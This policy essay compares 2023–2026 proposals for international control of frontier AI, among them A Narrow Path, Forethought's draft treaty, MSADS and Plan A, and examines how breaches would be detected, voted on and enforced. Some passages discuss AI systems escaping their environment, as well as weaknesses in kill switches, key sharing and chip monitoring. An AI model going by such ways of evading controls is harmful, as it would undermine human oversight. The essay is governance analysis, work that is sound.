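MIRI proposes monitoring much smaller operations than MAGIC would. Its draft would require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP and of any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, which is two standard servers. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they could not practically break the main ban, but they could reach 10^22 in 18 days. The draft also prohibits post-training, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in six months.

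Developers can now improve a model considerably after the main training run, and a single limit on training misses part of that gain. It also misses the extra computation a model can use while working out an answer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), in a later revision, would therefore cap the rate at which a system may compute when in use, starting at 10^20 FLOP a second, the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. An inspector would have to catch a violation while it was happening or rely on the operator's logs.

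In *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month as MAGIC, the consortium would update the thresholds itself, as Forethought's institution would. The consortium's scientists would probably be the best judges of what a given number of FLOP can achieve, but they would also have a stake in the answer. A tribunal hearing a case against, say, a Brazilian laboratory would need the authority to ask whether the threshold was reasonable as well as whether the laboratory had crossed it.

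### A Narrow Path: national regulators first

*A Narrow Path* assumes that advanced AI could cause human extinction and proposes a three-phase response meant to hold for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, countries would adopt laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence in that time. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep those controls in place. Phase 2 would develop the science needed for powerful AI that people can control.

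The national rules of Phase 0 go beyond a FLOP count. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment they run in. Developers would have to show that a model's abilities are bounded and predictable, and get a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

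Whether someone had broken these rules would depend on definitions as well as records. One reader objected that the ban on AI improving AI would be unpopular or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. Another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found in this sense. On that reading, a company that let a chatbot tune the training code of its next model might be in breach, and a regulator would have to decide how much help counts as improvement, which is the kind of expert dispute that a simple threshold was supposed to avoid.

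The plan also depends on regulators who can act against their own governments' wishes. An American regulator could be weak for many reasons, but a court could at least hear a complaint about it. A Chinese regulator would belong to a state that the Communist Party directs, so a national laboratory with the party's support would have little to fear from it. If the laboratory's training run went over the limit, a colleague of the people who had approved the run would make the first official decision on whether it had done so. An international body that relied on the Chinese regulator's report would have the same problem, which is one reason for the institutions of Phase 1.

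### GUARD, the commission and the tribunal

Phase 1 adds an international commission, an AI tribunal and a laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The important difference from MAGIC is that the laboratory need not also investigate breaches and rule on them. The natural division would be for the commission to investigate and the tribunal to settle disputes about the commission's findings.

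How well this works depends on the order in which the two bodies act. If the commission can only accuse and the tribunal must rule before anyone is punished, the accused gets a fair hearing, but a month-long training run could end before the tribunal scheduled one. If the commission makes the finding and the tribunal hears appeals, the process resembles Euratom's, in which the Lingen finding took eleven weeks and its review more than two years. Either way, ControlAI's commission would probably need the power to halt a run on suspicion, and the tribunal would decide afterwards whether the suspicion had been reasonable.

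Under Phase 0, computing providers would need a way to shut a system down. A reader of ControlAI's announcement worried that a provider would hesitate to use its own kill switch because of the cost. He suggested that the regulator hold the switch and that companies be able to sue for damages if it acted needlessly. The regulator would then have to pay for false accusations, but shutdowns would not be delayed. The tribunal would be a sensible place to hear such claims. The arrangement would work less well against a state, because a government that had hidden a run would not have given anyone else a switch.

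Who can bring cases to the tribunal matters as much as its powers. The harshest penalties in Phase 0 fall on companies, but a company could ordinarily challenge them only in its own country's courts. If a British judge agreed with a British developer that the commission had miscounted its FLOP, Britain would have to choose between obeying its own court and meeting its treaty obligations. If companies could go directly to the international tribunal, as the Portuguese uranium producer ENU could go to the European Court of Justice, a single body would settle these disputes. Governments could also bring cases against one another there. If only governments could appeal, a company would need official backing to have its case heard, as under Intelsat.

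Whether GUARD itself could be in breach depends on which of the plan's limits bind it. *Keep the Future Human* describes *A Narrow Path* as funnelling all frontier development through a single international entity, with strong institutions to oversee it, alongside categorical prohibitions. GUARD has to be free to train larger models than anyone else may, so a size limit for outsiders cannot also bind it. But it could obey prohibitions on behaviour, such as a ban on systems that escape their environment or improve other AIs, and still fulfil its purpose. If those prohibitions applied to GUARD, the tribunal would have a standard by which to judge it, which MAGIC's design lacks.

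The tribunal would still need a complainant and some evidence. The commission would need the power to enter the laboratory, read its logs and interview its staff without the managers' permission, and at least some member governments would have to be willing to accuse a project they had paid for. Executive summaries seldom cover such details, and ControlAI's does not mention misconduct by the laboratory. It describes the threats to Phase 1 as geopolitical rivalry and "rogue development by state and non-state actors".

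### The objection to exempting the official laboratory

Critics have asked why a ban on dangerous AI should have any exception. A system that could escape human control would be just as dangerous in an international laboratory in Singapore as in a company's data centre in Texas, so rules about who is authorised to build it would not reduce the main danger.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, raised a version of this objection against an open letter that called for a halt to superintelligence. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He concluded that such a ban would need a sanctioned institution to build the technology the ban forbade. That institution would belong to a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police forces, so he saw a danger from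 concentrated power in addition to the technical danger.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply to the technical part. MAGIC would first build models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would make them more capable slowly, and only after a proof succeeded. If a proof failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. A sole developer can wait because, unlike a company in a race, it has no competitors. The exemption therefore allows the same activity under different incentives, and on this view most of the danger comes from the incentives.

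The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the monopoly holding and on someone being able to enforce the promise to stop. Fear of a hidden rival would bring back the pressure to hurry. MAGIC's members would also have reasons to keep going. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's later systems to automate a large part of the economy and the members to share the gains. A finance minister waiting for that money would not be a neutral judge of whether a safety proof was complete. A reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, which would also have given it investors to satisfy.

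Separate institutions are the best answer to this weakness. If a commission can halt GUARD and a tribunal can find it in breach, the promise to stop no longer depends on the laboratory's own managers. They are a less complete answer to Ball's worry about power, because the same governments would probably choose the commissioners, the judges and the laboratory's directors.

The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* favours international controls without an international laboratory. It argues that a politically realistic laboratory would try to catch up with the leaders and would do little for safety. A laboratory that absorbed every company during a pause would do more, but is probably unrealistic. The essay proposes a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the IAEA. The inspectors would never have to judge a laboratory that their own organisation ran.

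### Miotti's call for prohibition in 2026

Miotti's own emphasis has shifted in that direction. In 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that MAGIC's aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In February 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*, he argued for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In June he wrote in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September he urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

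A total ban on building superintelligence would simplify some compliance questions. No accused developer could claim to have a permit, and the institution enforcing the ban would not be judging its own competitors. A government that seized the institution's offices would get its files and inspectors, but no powerful AI system.

*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. Nobody can show that a system meets this definition without building and testing it, and by then the ban would have failed. A workable treaty would have to forbid something earlier, such as training above a threshold or building systems that improve other AIs. ControlAI's brief for British policymakers includes some such prohibitions, and would let a regulator prohibit specific dangerous behaviours even in models below the size limits. A breach of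 the size limits shows up in computing records, but a prohibited behaviour shows up only in tests of the model.

A ban on superintelligence also need not prohibit every official laboratory. *A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for 20 years while GUARD continued its research. Disputes would then be about whether GUARD's research had crossed into prohibited work on superintelligence.

In the meantime, the campaign is working through national parliaments, much as MAGIC was to begin with national moratoria. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and again called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then rally other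 states behind a global ban. British police and courts could enforce such a law against a company in London but not against a laboratory in Shenzhen or California, and Britain could accuse another government of a breach only after that government had signed a treaty.

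## Forethought's 2026 draft treaty: breach decided by weighted vote

Under the draft treaty that Forethought published on 26 January 2026, members would decide disputed cases by weighted vote. Each government's share of the votes would match its share of the project's equity, of which the United States would own 52%. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI". The draft has no tribunal, unlike ControlAI's plan, which would send disputed cases to one.

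The treaty is a plain-English appendix to a research note, part of a line of work that the author did not plan to continue. The author expected the specifics to be "almost certainly off-base" but included them so that readers could judge whether such a project might work. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the note, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it. One reason is that AI systems improving their own software may produce a smaller burst of progress than the author had feared. The other is that companies may solve alignment, getting AI systems to behave as people intend, for ordinary commercial reasons.

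### What members promise and what outsiders must prove

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Others, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP and would have to accept its safety oversight of the run.

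The note's summary describes this duty as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but its longer table has members stop training frontier models "for AI R&D". If Japan got approval for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a model that designs medicines, it would breach the summary's total ban, but under the treaty text it would be acting lawfully as long as the overseers were satisfied.

Non-members promise nothing, but they keep the project's benefits and their AI-related trade only while they are "in good standing". This means they must "verifiably" not have tried to train above the threshold without permission, and must not have carried out cyber attacks or other aggressive action against members. Countries in good standing get profits, access to models and a fair share of newly valuable resources.

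As well as money, countries in good standing get a more important promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people on their soil. Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues for such promises because outsiders who fear domination might steal model weights, take short cuts on safety or attack data centres. A vote to remove a country's good standing would withdraw the promise from the country that members most suspect of building a rival system, and so give it a stronger reason to do all three.

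The first condition is hard to meet because the draft provides no inspectors to whom non-members could demonstrate compliance. The word "verifiably" seems to put the burden of proof on them, and a country cannot easily show that nobody ever attempted a forbidden run in its data centres. It is also unclear whether a government fails the condition if a private company on its territory attempts such a run.

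The test has no starting date either. In the note's longer table, a country is in good standing if it agrees to stop training frontier models, but the treaty text requires a clean record. If a Chinese company had trained a model above 10^27 FLOP the year before the treaty took effect, China could qualify under the table by promising to stop, but might never qualify under the treaty text. The draft has no procedure for regaining good standing, so a country that had lost it would gain little by shutting its programme down.

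The second condition could exclude countries that have no AI programme. The draft does not define "aggressive action", and governments routinely break into one another's computers to gather intelligence. Members could therefore remove a country's good standing over a hacking case and then cut off its AI trade.

The draft sets no penalty for a member in breach. The other members could presumably withhold its profits or the frontier chips that membership entitles it to buy. One line mentions "members that are not in good standing", but the context suggests this is a slip for "non-members".

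### A vote without an inquiry

Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the votes for the organisation's major decisions and a simple majority for all others. Major decisions include whether a non-member is in good standing and the "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements". An accusation of breach would come to a vote as one of these two kinds of major decision.

The draft has no further procedure. It assigns nobody to collect evidence, gives the accused no right to reply, and provides no court or panel to review the result. Intelsat's Assembly, by contrast, had to consider a member's answer before expelling it. The note also mentions a board of governors with a seat for every country that has made more than 1% of the investment, but the treaty text leaves the board out. Even with such a board, a non-member accused of secret training would have no seat on it.

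The word "enforcement" may not cover the finding of a breach. If it means only the penalty, then deciding that a member has broken the treaty is an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone with its 52% of the vote. The other members' votes would then matter only for the punishment.

The draft provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has achieved AGI. The treaty is interim, and members must agree permanent terms within five years of that point, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The United States might resist an early ruling, since the permanent terms could reduce its share, as they did at Intelsat. Forethought could have had a similar committee judge whether a training run had crossed the threshold, which is a narrower technical question than whether a system counts as AGI.

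*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some of the missing bodies. It recommends an internal audit that goes beyond ordinary government oversight, and a team that estimates catastrophic risk separately from the people managing it. A geopolitics division would track adversaries' progress and plan responses to the theft of model weights, a rival's AGI or an attempt to seize power inside the project. Voters could read these bodies' reports before a vote, but the staff would work for the project, so a country accused of competing with it would have good reason to distrust the reports.

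### Counting the votes

Under the treaty, the United States holds 52% of the equity and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Countries in good standing share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

If every share carries a vote, the other members could never find the United States in breach without its support, because they would hold only 48% of the votes and a major decision needs 66.7%. The draft does not bar a government from voting on its own case.

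The United States and the eight smaller founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they need to find anyone else in breach. If the eight had equal shares, each would hold 1.875%, so a single dissenter would reduce the total to 65.1%, and the rest would need about 1.5 points from non-founders. The shortfall would be the same if one of the eight were accused and voted for itself.

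The result also depends on which shares count. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count towards the total in the two-thirds calculation. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could by itself find any other country in breach. It would also have 67.5% on the first day, before anyone had bought shares, if unsold shares did not count. Governments would then need to buy just over one percentage point of the equity to bring the American share below two-thirds.

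The treaty is also unclear about whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would get profits without votes. In that case, the United States would have an even larger share of the vote.

| Proposed finding | Shares that count | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
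| Against the United States | All 100 | Everyone else: 48% | Fails |
| Against a non-founder | All 100 | The nine founders: 67% | Passes |
| Against one of the eight smaller founders, with equal shares | All 100 | The other eight founders: 65.1% | Fails without about 1.5 points from elsewhere |
| Against any other country | 77, if companies own the 23% | The United States alone: 67.5% | Passes |
| Against any other country | 67, if the good-standing shares have no votes either | The United States alone: 77.6% | Passes |
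| Against the United States | 48, if the accused could not vote | Needs 32 of the 48 | Could pass |

Under the note's summary, major decisions would also need agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits this safeguard. With this rule, the United States would need five other founders to find anyone in breach, however large its share of the votes. Without it, the United States could outvote the other eight founders with the help of states that had bought in later. Anyone turning the draft into a real treaty should include the rule, although a case against the United States would still fail on the weighted vote.

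The result also depends on which status a country has when a vote on its good standing fails. If every country starts in good standing, accusers need two-thirds of the vote to end a country's good standing, so one with enough allies would keep it. If each country has to establish its good standing, as the word "verifiably" suggests, its supporters need two-thirds. The United States could then keep a country such as Brazil out of AI-related trade by voting no, regardless of the evidence.

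Voters would also gain a little from a conviction. The 10% is shared among countries in good standing, so if one lost its share, the others would presumably divide it. China has about 17% of the world's population and would be entitled to roughly 0.9 points of the ten, so removing it would raise the others' payments by nearly a tenth. That incentive is small compared with fear of a Chinese superintelligence, but it is a conflict of interest that a court would not allow in jurors.

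### Permits by simple majority

The two-thirds rule covers accusations, but it apparently doesn't cover approving a member's training run above the threshold or moving the threshold, since neither is on Forethought's list of major decisions. Unless the members treated them as major anyway, the United States could decide both with its 52% of the vote.

The United States could therefore authorise its own defence department to train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP outside the project. The treaty would still require oversight, but choosing the overseers would also be an ordinary decision. Other members could object that the training run defeated the purpose of the project, but they could not call it unauthorised. The United States would hardly need to block a finding of breach, because its conduct would be lawful.

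Moving the threshold could have the opposite effect on other countries. If the United States lowered it to 10^26 FLOP, a non-member that had earlier trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP might retroactively fail the good-standing test.

Both gaps would be easy to close by making permits and changes to the threshold major decisions. The United States would then need almost 15 points from other members before it could license itself. This would slow routine approvals, but few training runs would be large enough to need approval.

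### Switches, shared keys and scattered data centres

Because no vote can go against the United States, Forethought relies on physical measures in case an American government takes over the project's data centres after the project has developed AGI. The founders would have kill switches, and the project would place half its computing in other founding countries and encrypt the model weights so that only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock them. All three measures are in the note, but only the division of computing is in the treaty.

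Forethought suggests protecting the model weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from cryptography. In a simple version, three people hold shares of a secret number, and any two of them can recover it. If the secret is 7, the shares can be points on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x. Each holder gets one point: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. One point alone is useless, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. For nine founders and a quorum of six, the scheme uses a curve that takes six points to determine, and the secret is the key that unlocks the weights.

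If the United States, as host, broke the treaty, it would hold only one share of the key and would need five other founders to unlock the weights. The other eight could unlock them without the United States and carry on with their half of the computing. The members who kept to the agreement would therefore start from a good position, as they would have under the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among countries.

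The protection works only while the weights are in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, and training updates the weights continually. If the American government took over a working data centre, it might find the weights in the machines' memory. Some AI chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which would make the weights harder to extract. But American companies design most of those chips, and the government could order them to help.

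A simple kill switch has a similar weakness, because soldiers could cut the cable that carries the signal. A better design would stop the chips unless they regularly received new permission from abroad. Cutting the cable would then shut down the data centre, although engineers with physical possession of the chips might eventually bypass the lock.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use the switch. Suppose that after an American takeover each of the other eight would act with a probability of 50%, independently of the rest. If any one of them can stop the data centres, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%. If six must agree, the chance of a shutdown falls to 37 in 256, or about 14%. But if each founder also has a 2% chance every year of using its switch by mistake or under pressure at home, there would be a false shutdown in about 15%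 of years under the one-founder rule and almost never under the six-founder rule.

These probabilities are invented, and real governments would not act independently, since allies who share intelligence might all believe the same false report. Still, a switch that reliably deters the host will sometimes stop the project for no good reason, and the draft provides no way to decide afterwards whether a founder was justified in using it. If the United States accused Canada of misusing its switch, the finding would need two-thirds of the votes in a ballot that included Canada.

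Forethought concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" kill switches. In a footnote, it suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the project's chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller founders would own 15 of every 67 chips, or 22%. Even if they destroyed them all, the United States would still have more than three-quarters of the project's chips, minus any that were abroad. This version would work as a protest but would probably not stop a takeover.

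None of the switches would help if American officials secretly copied the weights. The data centres would keep running normally, so the other founders would see no reason to act. Shutting the data centres down later would not destroy the copy, which the United States could run on computers outside the project. It controls most of the world's AI computing, so it would still have plenty of chips even if the project's data centres were spread out.

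As another safeguard, the treaty would let members constrain the "model spec", the document that sets out how an AI system should behave, to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. An AI trained that way might refuse to help with a takeover, but a government that had the weights could try to retrain it to be loyal to that government. Forethought's treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. That is still a research goal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it against a government with plenty of chips.

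The other founders may get more protection from their place in the chip industry. Forethought suggests that they could press the United States to accept the project by threatening to withhold chips or the Dutch-built extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They could make the same threat after a breach, without any vote. But Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that American dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The United States would be most tempted to take over the project when AGI was close, and by then it might already have the chips.

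The physical measures would work much better against the smaller hosts. If Germany seized a data centre with a tenth of the project's chips, it would have one share of the key and would face a coalition with nearly all the remaining computing. The measures may also make leaks more likely, because every additional host country gives thieves another set of buildings, officials and engineers to target. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project.

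### Why Forethought gives the United States a majority

Forethought defends the 52% mainly because it thinks the United States would not accept less. The United States is the strongest country in AI, so without an international project it would probably dominate anyway, through its companies or a national programme. If so, the fair comparison is with a world in which other governments have no votes at all. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the voting rules by arguing that most of the benefit comes from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions, and that the United States can run everything else from day to day.

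The second reason is speed. A small group of allies can reach agreement faster than the United Nations can, and a member with a majority of the votes can make routine decisions alone. Forethought notes that the United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes in 1964, and that important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. The arrangement took two years to negotiate and produced a worldwide satellite system by 1969.

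The weights should be fixed because, if votes followed population, a country could take control by adding people. Forethought argues that AGI could make very rapid population growth possible, including growth in the number of digital citizens. One vote per country has a different drawback, since around 100 of the smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

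These are good reasons for giving the United States a large share, but weaker reasons for letting it block a finding against itself. One of Forethought's chief aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, and it expects a coalition to help because "even if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose this". The others could vote to find Japan in breach if its government took that turn, but against an American government they would have only the switches, the shared key and whatever pressure they could apply outside the treaty.

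Forethought could keep the American majority for ordinary business and still bar an accused member from voting on its own case. If the United States were accused, the other members would need 32 of the remaining 48 votes and, under the rule in the summary, six of the founders. The eight smaller founders would have only 15 votes together, so they would need 17 more from a good many other governments. The United States might well refuse to sign on those terms. If it did sign, a conviction would still not force it to open its data centres, but the founders would know when to stop sharing the key and suppliers would know when to stop sending machines.

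### Who would refuse to join

The Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would together have 67% of the votes. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%, which is too little for a major decision if every share counts. One reader of Forethought's note called the plan "a permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes" that nobody else could stop, but wrongly gave those five countries the whole 67%. The plan is also meant to be temporary, although the draft has no provision for what happens if the talks on permanent terms fail.

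The reader's underlying complaint is still a good one. A bloc of nine governments could find any other country in breach, because the rest of the world has 33% of the vote, just short of the third needed to stop them. The reader doubted that South America or the Middle East would accept this from a country that intervenes in their affairs, and noted that Europe was growing wary of the United States too. Forethought calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any say.

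Another reader argued for shared control over regulated private companies, because one company might pull far ahead of the rest, and even if several stayed level, their chief executives could be more of a clique than the heads of different governments. This is a fair point about who would control the technology, but an accused company could go to court in most democracies, whereas a country accused under the draft treaty would have no court to go to.

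Forethought defends the project's legitimacy partly by counting the people it represents. Moving from rule by one person to a system that represents a hundred million people gains eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Even if we accept that way of counting, it measures how many people have a voice in running the project. It offers little reassurance to the other seven billion people when the project's members vote on whether those people's countries may keep trading.

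China is the most important country that might refuse to join. Forethought encourages it to join and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier, though Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei". But China could buy at most the 23% on offer. Even with its portion of the good-standing shares, it would have about 24%, well short of the third it would need to block a finding against itself. The United States would have a permanent block, and Chinese officials would probably notice that difference first.

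The two governments have cooperated on narrower matters. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Neither side can outvote the other in such an agreement, so it is weak evidence that China would accept a body with an American voting majority.

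If China stayed out, the good-standing test would be the treaty's only means of putting pressure on it. A Chinese training run above the threshold could lead to a vote in which the nine founders had the two-thirds they needed. But American export controls already prevent China from buying many advanced chips, and China can build its own AI products, so the penalty would hurt it much less than it would hurt a smaller country that depended on imported models. The smaller country, however, would be far less likely to have built a rival system.

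## Shared data centres and AI 2040's Plan A: when each state judges for itself

Under Forethought's draft treaty, one vote would settle an accusation and bind every member. Under two other plans from 2026, governments would reach their own conclusions and act on them. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would gather most frontier computing under an international organisation, but its members could switch the machines off, or as a last resort bomb them, without the organisation's consent. Under Plan A, the deal set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China would watch each other's data centres without setting up a central laboratory, and each could destroy much of the other's computing.

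### Sabotage without a verdict

MSADS extends an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a system able to dominate it. Data centres are easy to disrupt, so every power could do this to every other, and each would hold back from building such a system for fear of losing its investment. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

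A government relying on MAIM would follow rival projects mainly through espionage. It would announce an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that might begin with cyberattacks and disrupted chip supplies and end with missile strikes on data centres and their power stations. Hendrycks and colleagues hope governments can make the standoff more stable by communicating these ladders clearly, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside them.

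MAIM involves no compliance finding because it doesn't depend on any state having made a promise. The threatened government judges its spies' evidence itself and need not show it to anyone. A state whose cooling system fails may not know whether it was attacked, or which of its projects provoked the attack.

### An organisation that its members can switch off

MSADS keeps the threat of sabotage but adds an institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would concentrate the chips that train and run frontier models in a few sites, starting with the largest existing training centres. AI research above a computing threshold would be lawful only under its supervision, so it would hold a development monopoly. As algorithms improved, the threshold would fall and the monopoly would cover more research.

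The IOCCR's government is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, whose six members later founded Euratom. It would begin with a strong executive able to act quickly, a council of governments to check the executive and a parliament that could dismiss it. The IOCCR could use its own advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

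The organisation could punish a member that used AI dangerously, refused an inspection or did restricted work outside the supervised sites. The member would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation, to all advanced models for a serious one, and to much of its computing in general in the most serious cases. More severe penalties would need the agreement of a larger share of members.

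Halting dangerous work takes fewer votes than punishing it severely. A large enough minority of members could pause AI progress even if the organisation opposed it, and could trigger remote off-switches in the data centres. MSADS suggests a threshold of about 30% of members for the switches, though it leaves open a figure above 50%. With 40 members and a 30% rule, 12 could shut down a data centre even if the other 28 objected. A bloc of roughly that size could prevent a finding of breach under Forethought's draft, but under MSADS it could shut down a data centre without any such finding.

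This makes it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore it. It also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, and 12 members could misuse the power to shut down a site over a trade grievance. A treaty based on MSADS would need a rule for switching the machines back on, because otherwise the same 12 could vote again every month and keep a site closed indefinitely.

A state with the means could also act alone, without the collective switches, in extreme cases by striking a data centre with missiles. This is partly why the sites would be remote. A strike requires no evidence or votes from inside the IOCCR, so it could stop the organisation itself if a faction or a single country captured it. Few of the plans address the danger of capture, and this one does so without giving the accused organisation a chance to reply.

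MSADS rejects a system of inspectors and verdicts on historical grounds. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while about 40,000 people worked in its secret weapons network, and Russia used its Security Council veto to prevent action over Syria's chemical weapons. The Syrian case shows the weakness of a shared verdict. The Soviet case also counts against MSADS, because Western intelligence services were judging for themselves and still underestimated the network about tenfold until defectors described it.

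The plan also involves coercion. It urges European governments to start the IOCCR and to announce, in deliberately vague terms, when they would act against AI projects outside it, including American ones. The author argues that a missile strike on a data centre need not bring nuclear retaliation, because Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and a French strike on a site in Texas would start a war between allies. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

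### Plan A: dozens of companies and two sets of auditors

In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

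Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the deal depends on controlling chips. (The blog's author wrote some of Plan A's text, so the account is sympathetic.) Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and inspectors from both sides would make sure that new ones went to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records. Both governments would then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could monitor their use. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two governments raised together.

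Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They put the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion.

The monitoring does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose devices in the data centres and a jointly trusted facility that could check a company's records without revealing its secrets.

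A large cluster of chips in an unlisted building would be a violation whatever it was computing, as with the atomic plants of the 1946 plan. Somebody would still have to find it.

If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since signing, which the team calls mutually assured compute destruction. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another copy of the interview summary, rivals might hold kill switches for each other's chips. They might also build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that an attack would kill no one and would not hit the rival's territory.

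This threat arises mainly because Plan A would let large amounts of computing power accumulate while forbidding companies to use it for the fastest kinds of AI progress. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, companies could use those chips to race to superintelligence much faster than if there had never been a deal. Forethought thinks this matters little to someone who already expects disaster, but a lot to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress. A false accusation that wrecked the deal could therefore do more harm than a small undetected violation.

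### How much a cheat could hide

AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects considers a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carries out its side competently. The team estimates with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or chips with the combined power of that many H100s. Astral Codex Ten uses a round figure of 1.5%, slightly above the top of the range.

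A small share of the world's computing would be a lot of chips by 2030. At the rate used earlier for MAGIC's threshold, 1.5 million H100s would reach Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. The project would be weak only compared with the monitored companies, which would have perhaps a hundred times as much computing and would keep adding more.

The team's estimate of 1.5 million covers what China could hide at the start, and doesn't account for later discovery through power use, leaks or espionage. The team thinks the United States would very probably discover a project of that size in time, but is less sure of this than of the estimate.

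Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a partial check on the numbers, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing. The range is wide even though the smuggling has already happened, so we should be cautious about any forecast for 2030. But Epoch was counting smuggled chips, many of which may sit in data centres that China would declare under a deal. American officials also lacked the access to Chinese records that they would have under Plan A.

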